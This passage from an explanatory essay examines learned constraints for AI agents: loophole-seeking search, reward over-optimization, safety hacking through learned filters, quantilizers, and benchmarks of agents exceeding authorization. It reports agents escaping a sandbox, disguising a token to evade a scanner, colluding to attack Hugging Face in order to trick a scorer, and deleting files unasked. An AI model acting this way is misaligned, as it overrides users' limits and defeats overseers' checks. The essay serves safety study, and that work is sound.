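Forbidding the plans that got through may not help for long. If the constraint blocks "a colleague recommended you", the next best campaign may use "your name came up in conversation", which misleads engineers in almost the same way. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the banned behaviour probably scored highly under the original objective, so a very similar plan is likely to score highly too.

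According to *nearest unblocked*, a page on the Alignment Forum, this problem should keep coming back under three conditions. First, the system chooses plans by their consequences, or by some other search that can find a substitute when one plan is blocked. Second, there are too many similar plans for anyone to be sure they have described them all. Third, the system lacks a complete account of what people value. With one, it could exclude every bad plan at once. Noughts and crosses is safe from the problem because a programmer who bans the centre square can check that no other square serves the same purpose. But someone who bans giving people heroin to make them happy can't check every other chemical.

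Makers of recreational drugs have behaved much this way. Britain used to ban these drugs by name or chemical family, and manufacturers sold close variants that the lists didn't cover. In 2016 Britain banned the supply of any psychoactive substance, with exemptions for products such as alcohol, caffeine and nicotine.

Because of this problem, Shah expects a capable system to find harmful plans if its norms stay fixed. He says it's too early to know how serious the problem would be for systems that learn norms, but thinks it might be manageable if the norms change as fast as the world does. That would be hard to achieve, because people often notice a gap in a norm only after someone has exploited it, and an agent can try 10,000 campaigns before the first engineer complains.

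The inference loop in inverse constraint learning already in effect patches the constraint repeatedly, so the finished constraint covers the loopholes that the search found during training. But that search has limits. Zhang and colleagues, for example, select their invented violations partly by a learned estimate of the reward still to come. An agent with a better model or a wider search could find high-reward plans that training never tested.

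### Over-optimization of learned rewards

Researchers have studied this effect of search mainly with learned rewards. Developers often train language models against a reward model, which predicts which answers people would prefer. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used one reward model in place of people and trained proxy reward models on its labels. They then optimized language models against the proxies and scored the results with the first reward model.

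The proxy score kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized model and the original, measures how far optimization has moved the model's behaviour. The constants α and β depend on the size of the reward model and its training data. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, for example, the true score peaks when d is about 2.7 and falls back to its starting value by 7.4. Larger language models showed about the same amount of over-optimization as smaller ones. Penalizing divergence during training didn't measurably improve the true score at a given distance from the original model.

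*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits methods that train on people's preferences without a separate reward model. Khalaf and colleagues reported in 2025 that choosing among a model's answers at the time of use can also lower the true reward. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that the pattern is consistent across training methods and model sizes, and that retraining the reward model on new human feedback slows it, but with diminishing returns.

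More data helps only slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, find that the achievable improvement grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the divergence allowed from the original model. When data is the limit, doubling the improvement therefore means going from about 1,000 comparisons to about a trillion. They fitted this rule to experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, using a large reward model in place of people, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

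Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) prove in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that, under certain conditions, avoiding catastrophe would take an impractically large amount of information about what people want if a sufficiently capable agent pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. Random behaviour is safe in their model because an agent needs skill to do serious damage. Limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable.

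These results don't transfer directly to constraints. An optimizer pushes a learned reward as high as it can, but a plan only has to pass a learned constraint once, and it gains nothing by passing with a wider margin. Marklund and colleagues distinguish objectives that score outcomes from those that judge actions themselves. A rule against lying to engineers judges actions, so their theorem doesn't cover it, although it might cover an agent that treats the rule as one more penalty on outcomes.

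### Search through a learned safety filter

*Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a case much closer to Ruth's agent. A system draws N outputs, removes those that a learned filter classifies as unsafe, and returns the one with the highest learned reward. The paper calls it safety hacking when the returned output passed the filter but is unsafe.

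In their simplest example, the chance of safety hacking with N samples is 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ, where ε is the share of outputs that are unsafe but pass the filter. This is the same formula as for the fake recommendations. If ε is ten times smaller, it takes about ten times as many samples to reach the same risk. More generally, they prove that safety hacking becomes almost certain as N grows, however accurate the filter is on average, if unsafe outputs dominate the very highest rewards among those that pass.

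They illustrated this with a simulation in which 39% of outputs were safe and passed the filter, 1% were unsafe and passed, and the filter correctly rejected the rest. The safe outputs were better on average, but the learned reward was much noisier for the unsafe ones and was sometimes far too high. When the system drew one sample, 2.3% of the outputs it returned were unsafe. When it drew 8,192 samples, 99.96% were unsafe. Choosing at random among the outputs that passed kept the rate close to 2.3%.

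The effect was smaller with a real language model. Wachi and colleagues sampled up to 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from tests of harmful requests, and used a separate classifier to decide which answers were really unsafe. With one reward model, the rate of safety hacking rose from 9.1% with one sample to 13.4% with 256. With another, it fell to 6.8% on the same answers and with the same filter, because that reward model more often ranked a safe answer highest.

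This is the best evidence here that over-optimization can affect constraints as well as rewards. But safety filters usually learn from examples that people have labelled safe or unsafe, whereas inverse constraint learning has to infer what violations look like. The samples were also independent. Wachi and colleagues didn't test an agent that adjusts each plan according to what passed last time, which might find the filter's errors faster.

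Errors in a constraint can also make a planner too cautious. In *Cross-entropy optimization with prioritized constraints* (2026), a planner had to reach a goal without entering a forbidden disk or leaving its workspace. It succeeded with a constraint learned from the whole workspace. When the constraint was learned from only half of the workspace, or when random noise was added to exact distances, the planner stopped short of the goal because it treated safe areas as forbidden. It broke the constraints in three of five runs when they were exact but its model of movement had the speed wrong by 80%.

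A likely reason for the excessive caution is that a path has to pass at every step. If a constraint has an independent 1% chance of wrongly flagging each safe step, only 37% of safe 100-step paths will pass. By the same arithmetic, a harmful plan with several separate breaches is less likely to pass. But the planner's errors about speed show that even a correct constraint isn't enough. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) warns that search favours plans whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically, so a plan can satisfy a learned cost limit and still exceed the real one.

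### Confidence in the constraint

One reply is to make the constraint stricter where the evidence is thin. The method of Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues lets the user choose a confidence level λ, such as 90%, and aims to infer a constraint that is at least as strict as the true one with that confidence. For a course of action τ, let φ(τ) be the share of people who would judge it safe. Instead of a single best estimate of φ(τ), the method uses a cautious value φ*(τ) such that

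P(φ(τ) ≥ φ*(τ)) ≥ λ

It represents the uncertainty with a beta distribution, a standard distribution for unknown proportions. A neural network compares τ with each demonstration and adds to a running count of evidence that τ is safe or unsafe. For example, eight counts in favour and none against give a cautious value of 77% at 90% confidence. With 98 in favour and none against, the value rises to 98%.

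In tests with simulated robots at 70% confidence, the violation rate fell below 30% in every task except the pendulum. Raising the confidence for the walking robot from 30% to 90% reduced violations but also reduced the reward. More demonstrations allowed a less restrictive constraint at the same confidence. Users can therefore tell when to collect more data, which they couldn't do with earlier methods.

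However, the method sets its confidence level for one course of action at a time. An agent that picks the best of 1,000 campaigns will tend to pick those whose safety the constraint overestimates. To be 90% confident about all 1,000 at once, a simple correction requires 99.99% confidence in each. With eight counts of evidence, the cautious value then drops from 77% to 36%, and the agent may have to reject campaigns that nearly everyone would accept. With 98 counts it drops only to 91%, so the correction is much less restrictive when there are enough relevant demonstrations.

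That calculation also assumes the beta distributions are accurate, even for campaigns unlike any Ruth ran. Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't guarantee a policy that never violates the true constraint.

### Treating unfamiliar plans as forbidden

The page on nearest unblocked strategies recommends approving a conservative set of plans instead of listing bad ones. Britain's 2016 drug law does this by listing exempt products. Restricting an agent to mixtures of demonstrated policies is an extreme version of the same approach.

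A milder version penalizes uncertainty. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (2026) trains robots from recorded data and rates an action as less rewarding and less safe when the model's predictions of its effects are uncertain. Stronger penalties made the robots keep to their constraints more reliably.

Wachi and colleagues show mathematically why it helps to stay close to familiar behaviour. Let κ be the share of outputs that are unsafe among those that pass the filter, and let C measure how far the final choice departs from the ordinary mix of passing outputs, with C = 1 meaning no departure. The chance of an unsafe choice is then at most

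κ + √((C − 1) κ (1 − κ))

If κ is 1%, the chance of an unsafe output is at most about 4% when C is 1.1 and 11% when C is 2, however many samples the system draws. Even with no departure, the chance is still κ, because the restriction can't remove unsafe outputs that the filter has let through. The restriction can also increase the rate of unsafe outputs when the reward model favours safe answers. In the language-model experiment where searching lowered the rate to 6.8%, a method that limited the search had a rate of 8.7%.

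If a learned model measures familiarity, an agent can search for plans that the model wrongly accepts as familiar, just as it could with the original constraint. A campaign of 1,000 plausible lies might look very familiar if each message closely resembles one that Ruth sent.

### Quantilizers

Quantilization limits the search itself. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed it in a paper that MIRI announced in *New paper* (2015). Her motivating example is a system that maximizes its stock market winnings without regard for whether it causes a crash. A quantilizer ranks the plans a person might produce and picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of taking the best plan it can find.

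Suppose people choose plan a with probability D(a). A quantilizer chooses it with probability

Q(a) ≤ D(a) / q

A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% can therefore make any plan at most 100 times as likely as it is among people. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) gives the resulting bound on harm: if people's plans do k unmeasured harm on average, and unmeasured effects are never beneficial, the quantilizer's plans do at most k/q on average, where q is the fraction it samples from (here 0.01).

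The cost is in performance. Suppose that one in 10,000 of recruiters' campaigns is harmful, and that the rewards of their campaigns follow a normal distribution:

| Share sampled from | Average reward, in standard deviations above the human average | Highest possible chance of a harmful campaign |
|---|---|---|
| All (imitation) | 0 | 0.01% |
| Top 10% | 1.75 | 0.1% |
| Top 1% | 2.67 | 1% |
| Top 0.01% | 3.96 | 100% |

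Narrowing the selection from the top 10% to the top 0.01% roughly doubles the gain but multiplies the highest possible risk by 1,000. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls the method risky because narrowing the selection seems to improve performance until a failure that may be sudden. It also notes that a quantilizer has no particular reason to make its successors quantilizers.

The guarantee applies to whatever the quantilizer samples as a unit. If an agent samples from the top 10% separately at each of ten steps, it can be up to ten billion times as likely as a person to produce a particular ten-step plan. Sampling whole plans avoids this but requires a good model of how likely people are to produce each plan.

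Carey tested quantilizers on three simple games, using recordings of human play and deliberately flawed rewards. One game rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers achieved better true scores than the reinforcement learners in all three games. But they did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two, and in the hopping game only the quantilizer that sampled from the top 1% clearly beat imitation. The formal guarantee didn't strictly apply to these quantilizers, because they were approximations trained on a few hundred to a few thousand recordings.

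A quantilizer could work alongside a learned constraint. If one in 10,000 human campaigns is harmful and the constraint misses one in 1,000 of those, then one in ten million campaigns is harmful and passes. Sampling from the top 1% of the campaigns that pass gives a chance of harm of at most about one in 100,000. This bound holds if the constraint flags few safe campaigns and misses no more than one in 1,000 of the harmful campaigns that people actually produce.

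But Ruth's company wanted an agent that could do things no recruiter can. A quantilizer based on recruiters' behaviour would never send 60,000 individually written messages in a day, because no recruiter could do that by hand. Carey proves that if a strategy gives any probability to a plan that people would never produce, the demonstrations don't limit how much unmeasured harm the strategy could do.

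## Unstated limits in today's AI agents

Most of today's AI agents run on language models. Developers train these models to predict huge amounts of human writing, then adjust them using example answers and people's judgments of their output. A surrounding program, called a framework here, lets the model use tools such as an email account or a command line. If Ruth's company built its recruiting agent this way, the model would already contain much information about how people react to unwanted messages before anyone showed it her records. Inverse constraint learning is worth using only if it adds to what the model already contains.

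### What people write about norms they can't define

People who can't say how much force is too much can still write about particular cases. A patient complains that a porter left bruises on her wrist, or an inquiry finds one restraint excessive and another reasonable. To predict such documents well, a model has to learn some of what separates the cases people condemn from the ones they accept, even if none of the writers defines the limit.

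People have written plenty about ruined funerals and angry mourners, and demonstrations usually lack this kind of material. Writing also covers grave prohibitions that rarely show up in behaviour. For example, novels, news reports and trial records leave little doubt about how people regard cannibalism.

Written complaints often include reasons, which can apply to cases that no demonstrator could reach. Ruth's records contain nothing about sending 60,000 messages a day. But people have complained about junk mail for decades, often because it wastes their time, and that reason applies to 60,000 well-written messages too. The reason may not settle the matter, since many of those complaints were about messages that nobody had bothered to write for the reader.

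Written records also have gaps, because people tend to write about what surprises or upsets them. If every porter in a hospital walks round to where the patient can see him, nobody has much reason to mention it. A complaint that someone held "too hard" doesn't record how much force they used, and Mia's colleagues may never have written a word about evening emails. The people who complain may not be typical either.

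Recordings therefore probably add most about physical skills, local practices and courtesies too ordinary to mention, and least about serious prohibitions that a whole society shares. To test this argument, researchers would have to compare what a model learned from writing with what it could have learned from behaviour. The tests that follow instead examine whether agents act on norms that their training text almost certainly covers.

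### Requests with unstated requirements

*Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested whether agents meet requirements that users expect but don't mention. For example, a user might ask an agent to delete old documents to free up space, expecting it to spare current projects and any file without a backup. The agent can discover these facts by looking around, but the request doesn't tell it to.

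The test has 205 scenarios, based on actions available on an iPhone. They cover unstated goals, irreversible harm, privacy and accessibility. An agent passes a scenario only if it meets every criterion. The best of the 16 models, GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3% of scenarios, although it met an average of 72.7% of the criteria per scenario. Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on irreversible harm, at 50%. Newer models weren't reliably better. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of scenarios, but its successor, GPT-5.1, passed only 20.5%.

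These figures don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, because the scenarios were made to be difficult. A language model revised each draft to make other models fail, and the researchers kept a scenario only if at least one leading model scored 70% or less and at least one scored 100%. Claude Opus 4.5 simulated the phone and GPT-5.2 judged the results, although Sirdeshmukh and Wetter report that GPT-5.2's judgments closely matched people's on a sample. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter work for Labelbox, which sells training data to AI developers and so benefits when tests reveal weaknesses. The agents couldn't ask the user questions. Developers have released newer models since the test appeared in February 2026.

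Many of the criteria have little to do with restraint. In one scenario, a user wants to share a pair of earbuds with a colleague to listen to a podcast together. The agent should switch to mono sound and balance the volume. This requirement is unstated, but it doesn't come from a norm against using stereo.

Even when a failure involved a norm of restraint, the agent may have learned the norm but lacked the facts it needed to follow it. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter examined 156 partial failures in which the agent could have found the information it needed. One common pattern was that agents acted without looking for it. For example, an agent that deletes the only copy of a file may have learned that people don't want that, but not checked for a backup. A better constraint wouldn't fix this unless it also required the agent to check.

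### Removing the stated limit

*Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that write and run software on a user's computer. In one task, the user asks for a quick tidy-up of a folder that contains two pieces of rubbish, two project files and an old file with the only copy of the login details for a live system. A careful agent deletes the rubbish and asks about the rest. Three of the four agents in the paper's illustration deleted the login details.

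To measure how much depends on stating the limit, they ran 76 tasks with and without a passage that set out what the agent was allowed to do. The two versions were otherwise identical. With the agent framework Claude Code, three models gave these results:

| Model | Overstepped with the limit stated | Overstepped with the passage removed |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 0% | 17.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 3.9% | 21.1% |
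| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9% | 15.8% |

The typical effect is probably smaller. Qu and colleagues chose the 76 tasks by hand, and when they varied other features of the tasks at random, the difference for GLM-4.6 fell from 17.1 percentage points to 2.6. A repeat run of MiniMax-M2.7 without the passage gave 6.6% instead of 21.1%.

They acknowledge that their method covers only limits that somebody can list before the test. Somebody could list the porter's rule about the fire door, but not his sense of how hard to hold a patient. *Implicit Intelligence* has the same restriction, since its criteria had to be clear enough to score. These tests can show that an agent doesn't reliably follow unstated norms, but an agent that passed them all might still break norms that nobody can state.

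Test designers also disagree about which norms an agent should follow without being told. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) reviews 80 safety and security benchmarks for agents and reports that 61% leave their requirements implicit, relying on a common sense that differs from one benchmark to another. One benchmark requires an agent always to ask before sharing private information, while another requires it to judge whether the social context is suitable. *OverAct* (2026) distinguishes what a user's words literally authorize from what the user would want, and measures only the first. Someone who asks a banking agent to check a balance might also be glad to hear about an unusual payment, but if the agent used an extra tool to find it, the test would count that tool use as overstepping.

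*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) bases its test on 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions. To illustrate the problem, the paper describes Emily, who asks an agent to suggest which emails she could archive or delete. The agent makes suggestions, but also archives and deletes some emails itself. Emily loses nothing important, but she has reason to object, because asking for suggestions implies that she will make the decision.

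The researchers turned the cases into 286 tasks and ran four recent models at two levels of reasoning effort in three frameworks. The agents exceeded their authorization in 19.2% of the 6,864 runs. The rate was nearly the same at low effort (19.3%) and high effort (19.1%), which suggests that the agents didn't overstep simply because they needed longer to work out what the user meant. In matched tasks, agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures (23.5%) than when malicious instructions were planted in the environment (17.6%). Each task had a five-minute limit, so the results may not apply to agents that work for days.

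### Incidents in which someone had stated the limit

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents' instructions ruled out such a break-in, so the incident does not show that they lacked tacit norms.

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes agents that were each assigned a practice target to attack. Each agent was told to use only one specified vulnerability and that other approaches would fail the task. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets couldn't be attacked that way. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, mainly to find out how the automated scorer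 worked so that they could trick it.

Wijk and colleagues, from the evaluation organization METR and the safety group Redwood Research, report that the agents realized the attack was out of scope and unethical. The agents joined partly because they were inclined to help one another. A learned constraint that identified the attack as forbidden would have added nothing unless it also stopped them. The investigators relied heavily on one of the models involved to analyse the transcripts, and they warn that its summaries may describe the agents' reasoning too favourably. In its summary of the incident, OpenAI also calls the agents' communication channels unauthorized and their actions misaligned with their assigned tasks.

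OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes another stated limit that a model broke. The model was told to post its results only to Slack, the company's internal messaging service, but the submission guide for the public benchmark it was working on called for posting them on the website GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a way out of its sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain it, and then posted the results publicly. An employee would normally realize that an employer's instruction outranks a benchmark's submission guide, and anyone could have stated that rule, even if no one had.

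A barrier can also convey a limit without words. In another of OpenAI's examples, a security scanner blocked a model's attempt to retrieve other systems' private solutions. The model then disguised its login token and told the user it was doing so to get past the scanner.

Some of the less serious cases are better candidates for unstated limits, because OpenAI doesn't say whether anyone had ruled the behaviour out. When a resource disappeared, the model logged into other machines belonging to the person it worked for. It also tried and failed to log into other employees' machines, without a good reason. In another case, it ran a command that would have stopped every program it had permission to stop on a machine, but the command timed out. Most office workers know not to go through a colleague's computer, and could easily say so if asked. So even these cases involve norms that people can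 express but usually don't need to.

### Learning constraints from text and from agents' records

Researchers have also tried to learn constraints for language models from examples. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, adapt the constrained decision problem to text. The state s is the text so far, and each action a adds the next piece of text. The learner receives demonstrations of desirable and undesirable behaviour and infers both a reward R and several cost functions Cₖ, one for each kind of harm. It then trains a policy to maximize

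E[ Σₜ R(sₜ, aₜ) ] − Σₖ βₖ E[ Σₜ Cₖ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where the weights βₖ adjust during training. The learner alternates between inferring these functions and training the policy.

The experiment was a proof of concept in a text-based navigation game. The learned constraints reduced violations when the danger zones moved, and eliminated them when the researchers used the constraints to fine-tune a small language model.

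The undesirable examples remove much of the guesswork from inverse constraint learning. Somebody has already marked them as bad, so the learner doesn't have to infer a ban from a gain the demonstrator gave up. This suits norms that people recognize but can't state, although the labels don't show what was wrong. In one example from Chua and colleagues, a model names Berlin as the capital of France and then insults the user. The learner would need other examples to find out that the error and the insult were both faults.

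Two systems from 2026 derive limits from records of what AI agents did. *AgentGuardian* (2026) describes recording how an agent uses its tools during a trial period, then restricting later runs to the recorded sequences of steps and kinds of input. This is close to forbidding anything that was not done in the trial, and has the same drawbacks. The policy might block a legitimate refund because it is larger than any in the trial, or permit something improper that went unnoticed during the trial. The demonstrations also come from an AI agent, whose usual behaviour may differ from what people would accept.

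*AgentGuard* (2026) instead starts from reviewed records of coding agents' mistakes. It looks for recurring patterns, turns them into conditional rules, and applies only the rules relevant to the current instruction. Because the mistakes are already identified, it avoids inferring that an action is forbidden just because agents didn't take it, but it can't find a rule that no agent has yet broken.

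Neither system looks for gains that a careful person passed up. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) contains 648 tasks that might provide such evidence, although their purpose is to test agents. Each task has a legitimate solution that takes some effort and a tempting shortcut that exceeds the agent's authority. If researchers recorded experienced office workers doing the tasks, and most of them took the longer route, the recordings would show them giving up time to respect the limit. The researchers would still need to check that the workers had noticed the shortcut.

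### Stopping to ask

A learned constraint could help an agent decide when to ask a person, even if nobody trusts it to decide what the agent may do. Suppose Mia's assistant has learned from her office's records that nobody emails after six. Before sending a message at eight, it could ask her whether to wait. If the pattern is only a habit, she loses only a few seconds answering. A robot porter could also ask before its first trip to the helipad.

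Two objections largely don't apply here: that avoiding something doesn't show it is forbidden, and that habit looks like principle. The learner no longer has to work out from the recordings whether an action is forbidden or just avoided out of habit, because a person can tell it.

Some evidence suggests that asking the user helps. In the tests by Zhang, Li and colleagues, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0% of runs, compared with 21.6% for those that didn't. The association remained after they adjusted for model, framework, reasoning effort and type of task. But the agents chose when to ask, so asking may not have caused the difference. Even if it did, having every agent ask would reduce the overall rate only from 19.2% to 14.0%.

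Qu and colleagues found a much larger gap between frameworks. OpenHands, which they describe as asking before it continues, overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs, depending on the model, compared with 5.4% to 27.7% for three more permissive frameworks. Yet Zhang, Li and colleagues found that the overall rates for OpenHands and two other frameworks were within two percentage points of one another. OpenHands's advantage may depend on the tasks and on how the researchers set it up.

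Too many questions would defeat the purpose. Suppose Mia's assistant takes 1,000 actions a week, and five of them would break a norm. If the constraint flags four of those five and 10% of the harmless actions, she gets about 104 questions, four of them about actions that would break a norm. She would probably start approving them without reading them. If the constraint flagged only 1% of the harmless actions, she would get about 14 questions. OpenAI faced a similar trade-off with a monitor that pauses a long session when the model seems to be bypassing a limit. The first version was deliberately conservative, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt less.

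The objection about human limits still applies, because the constraint may not flag a plan unlike anything a person could have done, and then the agent won't ask. Even if Ruth's agent does ask whether it may send 60,000 messages, she may not know. An agent that searches widely could also settle on a harmful plan that the constraint misses. The agents that attacked Hugging Face already recognized that they were out of scope, so a rule to ask permission would have helped only if something had made them wait for the answer.

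### Proposing rules for people to review

Mia's office could also run inverse constraint learning on its records and show the results to the staff. The staff might see "nobody emails after six" and "nobody books a meeting on Friday afternoon", and mark each as a rule, a habit or a coincidence. Deane and Ray's method already produces readable rules that people can reject, so it deals fairly well with habits that are mistaken for rules.

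Review can also catch some human limits. Ruth would see "at most 60 messages a day" and explain that she can't type any faster. But she might not think to add that her profession would object to more than 200, since that limit has never affected her.

The objection about avoidance still partly holds. Reviewers can remove false prohibitions from the list, but a norm that never binds won't appear on it. Porters reviewing rules learned from their own rounds would not find one about funerals. A group may also approve a rule that harms outsiders, as the estate agents would have approved theirs.

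Reviewing a tacit norm is harder, because people can approve only what they understand. If a neural network scores how firmly a porter holds a patient, its thousands of weights don't give reviewers a written rule to check. Reviewers could instead judge examples on either side of the learned limit, as in the recognition test described earlier. Putting the limit into a phrase such as "the minimum necessary force" might lose some of what the network had learned.

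### Checking written rules

Learned constraints could also help people find gaps in the rules they have written for an agent. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that extracts rules from written material, such as an agent's instructions, and checks records of the agent's work against them. A rule might, for example, require the agent to verify a customer's identity before changing an account. AgentPex deliberately leaves out inferred rules, which keeps its verdicts easy to justify, but it can't detect a rule nobody wrote down.

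A constraint learned from experienced staff might reveal an unstated limit. Suppose bank employees always phone a customer before closing an unused account, although no rule requires it and the call takes ten minutes. The bank could ask them why, and add the step to the agent's instructions if there is a good reason. Comparing learned constraints with the written rules can also reveal rules that people ignore. If the handbook forbids sharing passwords and staff routinely share them, either they are careless or the rule is unworkable, and the bank couldn't tell which from the recordings alone.

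Only people use the results, so an agent can't search the learned constraint for loopholes, though it can still search the written rules. If the learner mistakes a habit or a pointless omission for a norm, the mistake wastes some of the bank's time but doesn't block anyone's work. The check still misses norms that never bind.

It also can't reveal limits on actions that no human could perform. If Ruth's company compares its written rules with her records, it won't learn that the rules need to cover 60,000 messages a day. To find out what engineers would object to at that scale, the company would have to ask them directly or run a small trial.
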